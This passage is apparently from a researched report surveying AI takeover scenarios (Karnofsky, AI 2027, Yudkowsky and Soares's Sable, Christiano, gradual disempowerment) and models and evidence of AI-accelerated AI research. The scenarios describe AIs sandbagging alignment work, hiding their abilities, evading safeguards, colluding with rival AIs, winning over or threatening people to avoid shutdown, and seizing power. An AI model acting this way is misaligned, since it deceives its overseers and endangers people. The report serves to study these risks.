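The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each computer.

People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters". He thought they could get one by winning over or threatening people who would own the property for them. Everywhere else, the AIs would mostly behave well until they had enough weapons and robots to win. Karnofsky expected companies and armies to put AI in charge of a lot of equipment anyway, so the AIs would not have to build all of these themselves.

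He asked readers to assume that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, so the essay deals only with whether they could succeed. He used the same assumption to answer people who expect rival companies' AIs to keep each other in check. If the AIs side with each other, he wrote, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

This is a lot to assume. If each of 300 million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away in a given year, people would get about 300 warnings a year. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents of AIs stealing, lying or exploiting security flaws, but he doubted that the world would stop using AI because of them. He compared the situation to a revolution, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together. His argument therefore depends at least as much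 on people failing to act on warnings as on the number of copies.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The company concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and each system helps build the next.

| Date | Newest system | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
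|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 15 million people, or about a twentieth of the population in Karnofsky's account. Each copy is better at AI research than any human. Together, the copies make about a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, and they can't go faster because they are short of computing power for experiments.

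In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for appearing honest, so it learned to care about success and to treat honesty as a nuisance. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain trusts it with more and more work, including the design of its successor. Agent-4 plans to make that successor loyal to it.

The researchers notice that something is wrong when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment research, as if it had been using its intelligence to do the work badly. In October 2027 somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

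The story has two endings from here. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of only two members' votes.

If they continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. *AI 2027* gives December 2027 as probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control of their future. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it waits.

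During 2028 in the scenario, the United States and China each let their AI run special industrial zones, because each fears the other's weapons. People build the factories by following instructions the AI sends to their phones, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The Chinese AI works out what Agent-5, the American AI, is doing, but the Chinese AI is also misaligned, and the two make a deal. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a joint successor that secretly serves the two AIs. The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

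This is a sudden loss of control as defined here, because people lose their last chance to keep control within about three months of the leak. But most people would not notice for another two and a half years, while diseases and poverty are disappearing.

The story assumes that neither the need for factories nor rival AIs will be much of an obstacle, because people build the factories and the rivals make a deal. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and China offers a treaty, but this resistance fails because the people in charge of OpenBrain and the US government think they are winning a race.

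*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one possible future and says events in 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster, so that year's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

Their assumption that one company would have a clear lead soon looked doubtful, because by early 2026 several American companies were competing for first place. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore presents a variant in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. With AI making algorithmic progress 50 times as fast, one month brings about as much progress as four years at the ordinary rate. A rival one month behind might therefore still be much less capable, though it would reach the leader's current level sooner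 than a more distant rival would.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic trains an AI system, Sable, and has it work on a large collection of mathematics problems. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons in long lists of numbers that people cannot read, and gets better the more computers it runs on.

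AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that accompany a video of the story, quotes passages in which the AI Sable thinks for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips. A person would need about 14,000 years to think as many words as Sable does in that time. Sable develops new ways of thinking during the run, and a safeguard that worked on earlier models fails to raise the alarm. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but chooses not to because the proof would attract attention.

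The 14,000 years are less impressive than they sound because they are the combined work of 200,000 chips. Each chip produces 100 lists of numbers a second, or about 5.8 million in 16 hours. At one word per list, a person could think that many words in about a month. Sable therefore gets a huge number of parallel lines of thought, none of them very long. In the story, the chips work like brains that share their memories, so Sable can combine these lines of thought into a single, much greater intelligence. If the chips work more like 200,000 people talking to each other, they might repeat a lot of each other's work.

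AI in Context's video changed Sable so that it runs as many separate copies and reasons in ordinary language, like a more capable version of current systems. AI in Context wanted to show that the danger might not require any big change in how AI works.

Sable also makes other AIs. It arranges for Galvanic's smaller commercial model to be exactly what it wants, and it builds a version specialised in biomedicine but otherwise weakened so that it will follow orders. Later there is a global pandemic. A misaligned AI that builds other AIs has the same problem as its operators, since the new systems might not share its aims. Sable handles this by making its assistant narrow, while Agent-4 uses 300,000 copies of itself to research the problem, which about ten people at OpenBrain had been studying.

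The book also discusses how an AI could reach the internet or a factory if its makers tried to stop it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, thought this part was hardly worth including. People once said that nobody would be stupid enough to give an AI such access, and he thought the only reasonable response now was "lol".

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares called the carelessness of the company Galvanic and of humanity "one of the weakest points in the story". They added that this is where people should intervene, before the story has really begun.

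### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

The detail in these stories makes them easy to picture but not more likely. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) offers a more systematic way to examine them. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence has little effect on the world without knowledge and control. By "control" he means access, or the actions the AI is able and permitted to take.

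He breaks a fast catastrophe down into six conditions, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

- T1: Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
- T2: The agent either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe (T2a) or does not (T2b).
- T3: If it does not, it acquires the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- T4: It turns this knowledge into sufficient access quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
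- T5: With enough knowledge and access, it is able to cause a catastrophe.
- T6: It uses this ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the agent already has the knowledge or acquires it quickly. Luuk assumes that an AI will misuse its power and asks how soon it could gain that power. He does not estimate how likely an AI is to be misaligned.

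Power could pass to an AI agent by three main routes. In the first, the agent only has to get past whoever authorises the use of something that already exists and could cause a catastrophe, such as a weapons system. In the second, everything the agent needs is digital. In the third, it has to invent something physical, such as a new material or pathogen.

The digital route can be the fastest because the agent can try something on a computer, see whether it worked, and try again almost immediately. It can also move money or reconfigure a cloud service without waiting for anything to be built. Physical inventions take much longer to test. In drug development, making a molecule can take days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic can take months, and clinical trials take years. Running many experiments at once helps less when each one depends on the result of the last.

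Luuk used a simulation to see how much intelligence would help. An agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that are useful, then:

chance of picking a useful hypothesis = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gave the superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and the ordinary agent a β of 0.1. If 5% of hypotheses are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 90.5% of the time and the ordinary agent 14.5% of the time, so the superintelligent agent makes progress about six times as fast. This advantage approaches nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1) when hardly any hypotheses are useful and disappears when all of them are.

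In some runs, Luuk added ten approval gates, where the agent had to wait for authorisation. The table shows each agent's average completion time in the simulation's own units.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

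Luuk's simulation assumes that physical work is slow. He set each physical test to take 100 times as long as a digital one, and this accounts for most of the difference between the two. The limit of nine times also comes from his choice of 0.9 and 0.1 as the agents' β values. When he gave the weaker agent a β of 0.009, the limit rose to 100, and the superintelligent agent finished about 55 times as fast in the digital setting. Nobody knows which value of β best describes human scientists.

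Intelligence might also make the tests themselves faster, for example by producing better instruments. Luuk acknowledges that his model leaves this out, but replies that people or machines would first have to build and check the new instruments, which also takes time. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent a new physical technology in a few days, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could do so in a year.

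The gates slow the superintelligent agent by a factor of nearly five and the ordinary agent by only 1.6. Luuk concludes that restricting access works especially well against very intelligent systems. But in the digital setting, the superintelligent agent still finishes sooner with the gates than the ordinary agent does without them. The gates in the simulation also always hold, whereas a real superintelligence might find a flaw in them or persuade people to remove them. Luuk argues that persuading one employee should not be enough if several people must approve an action independently, though he admits that commercial pressure works against such delays.

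### Why a takeover could afford to be slow

Luuk's conditions count heavily against any story in which a superintelligence invents a new weapon and conquers the world within days. The accounts described here don't depend on a takeover that fast. In *AI 2027*, the AI research is digital and takes months, and the factories and robots take about two more years. According to the scenario, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because it risks very little by waiting but could lose everything in a failed coup.

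Agent-5 can wait because nobody is trying to stop it. Wiener's condition for keeping control was that people must notice, understand and act before the damage is irreversible. A machine can prevent that by working very fast or by keeping people from noticing for a long time. Agent-5 mostly keeps people from noticing, and the government then gives it the access that Luuk's gates are supposed to protect.

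Karnofsky's AIs could also spend a long time building resources in secret. Sable is harder to assess because its success depends partly on biology. Sable might take Luuk's first route if existing knowledge is enough to cause a pandemic. If it has to make new discoveries, it will need laboratory work, and each experiment will give people another chance to notice it.

Physical delays therefore give people time, but this helps only if people know something is wrong and still have the power to intervene. Several writers think people could lose that power without any AI planning a takeover.

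### Losing control gradually

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* described two ways power could pass to AI systems. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. An AI told to reduce reported crime, for instance, might discourage people from reporting crimes. As similar systems take over more of the economy and government, the figures keep improving while people lose the ability to work out what is really happening.

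In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, because seeking influence often helps them perform well in training. They behave well as long as good behavior is the best way to gain influence. Then a war or some other shock makes many automated systems fail at once, and people cannot manage without them. The loss of control is sudden, but it happens only because people had gradually come to depend on these systems. Karnofsky pointed to this essay as a more detailed version of the kind of scenario he meant.

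The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed in 2025 that many smaller harms could accumulate until society collapses, whereas most accounts describe one abrupt disaster. The harms she lists include manipulation, cyberattacks and biological threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of people's rights. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes her proposal.

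These harms can make each other worse. Suppose criminals use AI to imitate officials so often that people stop believing official phone calls. If a cyberattack then shuts down the water supply, many people will ignore the warning not to drink from the tap. A society might cope with either problem alone but not with ten such combinations in the same year.

This would not necessarily be a loss of control in the sense used here, because a collapsed society might have no working AI systems left to control. Kasirzadeh mainly describes how a catastrophe could happen without a superintelligence or a single decisive event.

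In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome in which the world still works but no longer serves people. They argue that economies and governments respond to people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

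A government that gets half its revenue from taxes on wages has to listen to workers, because a general strike would quickly cost it a lot of money. If AI companies later provided 95% of its revenue and AI systems did most of its administration, the same strike would hardly affect it. The government might still hold elections, but voters would depend on AI to tell them what the government was doing and to carry out any changes they voted for.

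The process can also spread from one area to another. AI systems that produce most of the media could influence how people vote, and companies that profit from AI could lobby for laws that let them use more of it. Nobody has to intend the final result, because each company or official may just be choosing the cheaper or more effective option.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these gradual accounts leave out too much of how societies behave. He argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Both accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, even though major technological changes usually cause conflict. People who lose their jobs may organise, politicians may see an opportunity, and countries may adopt AI at very different speeds.

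Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe as well as to what is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a major upheaval before anybody builds one. He calls this a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as automatic, because a change that takes twenty years gives people many chances to oppose it. But opposition works only if people can still put pressure on those in charge, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI gradually removes that ability. In the tax example, a strike would work well in the early years but badly later. People may also see little reason to strike early on, while AI is making most of them richer.

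Social conflict does not always slow AI down. In *AI 2027*, fear of China is the main reason OpenBrain keeps using a system that its own researchers distrust. Governments in the scenario act differently because they expect superintelligence, as Jedlička predicts, but they become less cautious. His argument gives good reason to expect a less orderly path than the gradual accounts describe, though not necessarily a safer one.

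### How gradual loss could prepare a sudden one

Sudden and gradual loss of control are competing predictions about what will happen first. If a misaligned superintelligence appears while people still run nearly everything, they could lose control before becoming dependent on AI. If progress is slower, they could become so dependent that they lose control without a takeover.

But gradual loss of control could also make a sudden loss much easier. Suppose the drug company from the first section lets its agent order compounds without asking. A year later it lets the agent run the laboratory, and then it stops checking most of the experiments because the agent is nearly always right. Each decision saves time and may be reasonable. A misaligned successor to the agent would then start with a laboratory, a budget and the trust of its operators.

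In Luuk's terms, this moves the company from T4b to T4a, because a system that once needed months to gain access now has it from the start. It also affects two probabilities in the argument for sudden loss, since the system has more opportunity to act and people have fewer ways to stop it. Forecasters who treat sudden and gradual loss as entirely separate risks could therefore underestimate the risk of sudden loss.

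*AI 2027* combines a gradual transfer of power with a sudden one. Agent-5 gains influence by giving good advice, and officials hand over decisions for more than two years before its successor attacks. In Christiano's second story, years of growing dependence also end in a sudden failure.

Keeping AI out of most of the economy would still leave a danger of sudden takeover. Karnofsky also considered a world in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a small share of their computers. An AI that escaped there would have plenty of other computers to run on and few other AIs competing for them. He borrowed the researcher Carl Shulman's description of this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." People in that world would still know how to run their own factories and governments, which would help them recover, but they would have to find the escaped system before it made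 too many copies of itself.

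## Measuring whether AI can speed up AI research, 2025 to 2026

In the scenario *AI 2027*, people lose control within months because AI speeds up progress on algorithms 50-fold. When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI could speed up its own development, no AI system did enough research to test this, but some now do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

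This figure is weak evidence about takeoff, because a company can write far more code without getting better AI any sooner. The more relevant questions are whether AI progress itself has sped up, and whether faster progress would speed it up further.

### The feedback loop

AI systems that help with research speed up the development of better AI systems, which then help more. The improvements can come from software or chips. Researchers mostly model software improvements and assume a fixed number of chips, because a company can use an improved program almost immediately, while better chips may need years of manufacturing and construction.

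The usual equation comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour:

rate at which A rises = k × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here k is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. If λ is lower, output less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth.

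As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI can do all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, and absorbing the new constant into k, gives:

rate at which A rises = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, growth slows if λ is smaller than β, stays the same if they are equal, and speeds up if λ is larger. The table shows one example of each, assuming the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

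| | λ | β | λ ÷ β | 1 + λ − β | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 31 years |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| Accelerating | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 years |

Chan and colleagues use the ratio λ ÷ β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but they are different quantities, as the last row shows, so an estimate of one can't be used in a formula that needs the other.

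To see how sudden the accelerating case can be, write g for the growth rate. The equations above imply that g itself rises at a rate of

dg/dt = c × g²

where c is λ − β. As an illustration, suppose g starts at 1 per year and c is 0.5. The solution is g = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5t), with t in years. Progress is twice as fast after one year, four times as fast after a year and a half, and ten times as fast after 1.8 years. At two years the formula divides by zero, and the pace becomes infinite.

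Nobody expects the rise to actually reach infinity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must limit the rise before then. The equation could still describe much of the rise well, just as exponential growth describes a population until food starts to run out.

The model also assumes that more efficient AI amounts to more researchers rather than smarter ones, so Ord calls its result a "labour explosion". He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

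AI could supply an enormous amount of research labour from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) per day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands whom leading companies employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as the best human researchers would need no more computing power than present systems.

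### Generation time

The equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy an improved system before benefiting from it. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it makes infinite growth much harder to reach.

If every generation takes at least a month, at most 24 fit into two years. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability after two years is finite too, however large the improvements are. The curve can reach a vertical asymptote (a date at which it becomes infinite) only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, which requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough. Good's machines would meet this condition if each took half as long to design as the one before. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow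 without limit and there would be no such date.

Ord proves that an asymptote requires only that the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. A process with shrinking generation times can meet both conditions even if each generation adds the same small amount.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. In one of Ord's examples, a system improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, which would make it about 310 times as capable after a year. Ord considers this kind of growth the default once a model takes generation time into account.

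He doubts that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but without changes to the underlying model it would probably soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI replaces slower human work, settle at a very high but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit.

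The absence of an asymptote is little comfort to people trying to keep control. Ord points out that making research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

### Estimates of the returns

Whether progress would accelerate at all depends on whether the returns to research effort are above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the main estimates in 2025 by comparing the past growth of research labour with that of software efficiency. Their central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

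Chan and colleagues averaged the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and used the averages to work out what full automation would do:

1. The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before.
2. The pace of progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings.
3. Efficiency now doubles roughly every 4.5 months, so nine doublings would take about 17 months.

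A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on the returns being above 1. If λ and β were both half as large, the returns would be the same, but each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months. The average for λ is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas economists usually assume that output less than doubles.

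The data behind the estimates are thin. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area. For two of the three areas, the 90% intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with others, including a range of 1 to 4 from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025. An earlier estimate for computer chess, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, was 0.83.

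Past data may also make the returns look too high, because the computing power available for training grew enormously over the same period. Some of the methods researchers discovered are valuable only in very large training runs, so part of the apparent improvement in software may be due to more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, so they may understate the value of making AI researchers smarter.

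### What could slow the feedback down

Diminishing returns are already in the equation, but Chan and colleagues discuss four other obstacles that the 17-month calculation leaves out.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company's chips can run 100 useful experiments a month, a million AI researchers could pick those experiments more carefully than a thousand people could, but they couldn't run more of them. The limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. This obstacle matters much less if small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, but nobody has enough data to settle whether they do.

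Training data could run short as well. On current trends, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers now let models attempt problems and learn from whether the answers are right. This method suits AI research quite well, since an agent can change a program and measure whether it runs better. It can be slower in biology, where testing an answer may mean waiting for cells to grow.

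Some research tasks may also stay hard to automate, and the rest of the work would then have to wait for people to do them, as with the chemist who spends a day checking each molecule. An explosion could still happen if AI took over these tasks quickly enough, but there is little evidence about which tasks they will be.

The last obstacle is slow processes, especially training runs, which can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. One training run could produce several doublings at once, but until it finished, the previous generation of AI would still be doing the research. This delay is Ord's generation time. Developers can partly avoid it by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

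The philosopher David Thorstad had raised some of the same difficulties in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that people who predict explosive growth in intelligence have not given nearly enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. His objections included that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical resources are limited. He also cited the chess programs that Yudkowsky had considered, whose ratings rose only steadily while their computing power grew exponentially.

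β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that trend alone does not settle the question. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet the doublings continued because the industry kept adding researchers. The answer depends on whether AI could supply the equivalent of more researchers fast enough.

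Thorstad's chess example depends on the scale. Chess ratings, as Ord notes, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so progress that is linear in rating points is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens the example, but it doesn't show which scale would best predict how good an AI is at research. Thorstad's demand for more evidence is also still well justified, because economists have tested the standard equation on growth of a few percent a year, and here it has to predict growth many times faster.

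### More AI researchers, or better ones

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to treating many weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI does on the tasks it can perform, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks it can perform.

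In his model, an intelligence explosion happens only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the company has to spread the same computing power across them.

Each condition has its own measure of returns, and both measures have to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by that of research labour, using logarithmic rates per year:

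0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from the length of tasks AI can complete. Half of a typical set of software and research tasks might take people an hour, while a few take weeks, so AI can do a larger share of the work as it manages longer tasks. He estimates that each doubling in the length of task AI can handle automates about 60% of the work people still do. After allowing for the part of this progress that comes from extra computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

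Both central estimates are above 1, though the one for efficiency is only slightly above. Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He says that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

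Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of everything else in the model combined.

In this model, acceleration could begin while people still do some of the research, as long as their share of the work keeps shrinking quickly enough. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI must first take over every research task.

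### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence about whether AI is already speeding up AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to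 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of the 90% increase, it alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

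Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for this acceleration. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

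*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. AI capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
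2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding it up two to three times without more experiments takes about the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees with her own calculation, but both numbers are rough. Her calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments are equally important, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

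The assessment also does not establish whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. But Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because later progress depends on how the returns and the generation time change. A company whose progress has doubled in speed might be starting a runaway process, or it might stay at twice the old speed for years.

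### A threshold, and a different answer from Google

Anthropic had committed to watching for this kind of acceleration. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),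 METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had done so. The company said it based this more on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models than on what it had observed from current ones. Its statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's measurement.

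Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI has automated some parts of the research while people remain involved. The technology news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

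Less than two months after that report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the phrase broadly, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do a lot of this without speeding up overall progress, for example if it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The company may also have changed its assessment as it used newer models.

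Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves, since they have different models, ways of working and internal measures. But if AI were already driving a general explosion in AI research, there would probably be clearer signs of it at more than one company.

### When AI might do all the research

Even well-informed forecasters had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

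The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the update's forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

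In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil predicted a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

The forecasters disagree about how much to infer from the recent acceleration. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. That estimate is a good reason to expect faster progress in 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as those AI already does. Even Erdil's more sceptical forecast of 20% is a substantial chance of superhuman AI within about two years, which would leave governments little time to prepare.

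### What faster research means for control

Faster AI research could bring very capable systems sooner and leave people less time to respond if one went wrong. It does not make a system misaligned or give it a way out of its sandbox. A company could do ten years' research in one and still have a system that does what the company asks.

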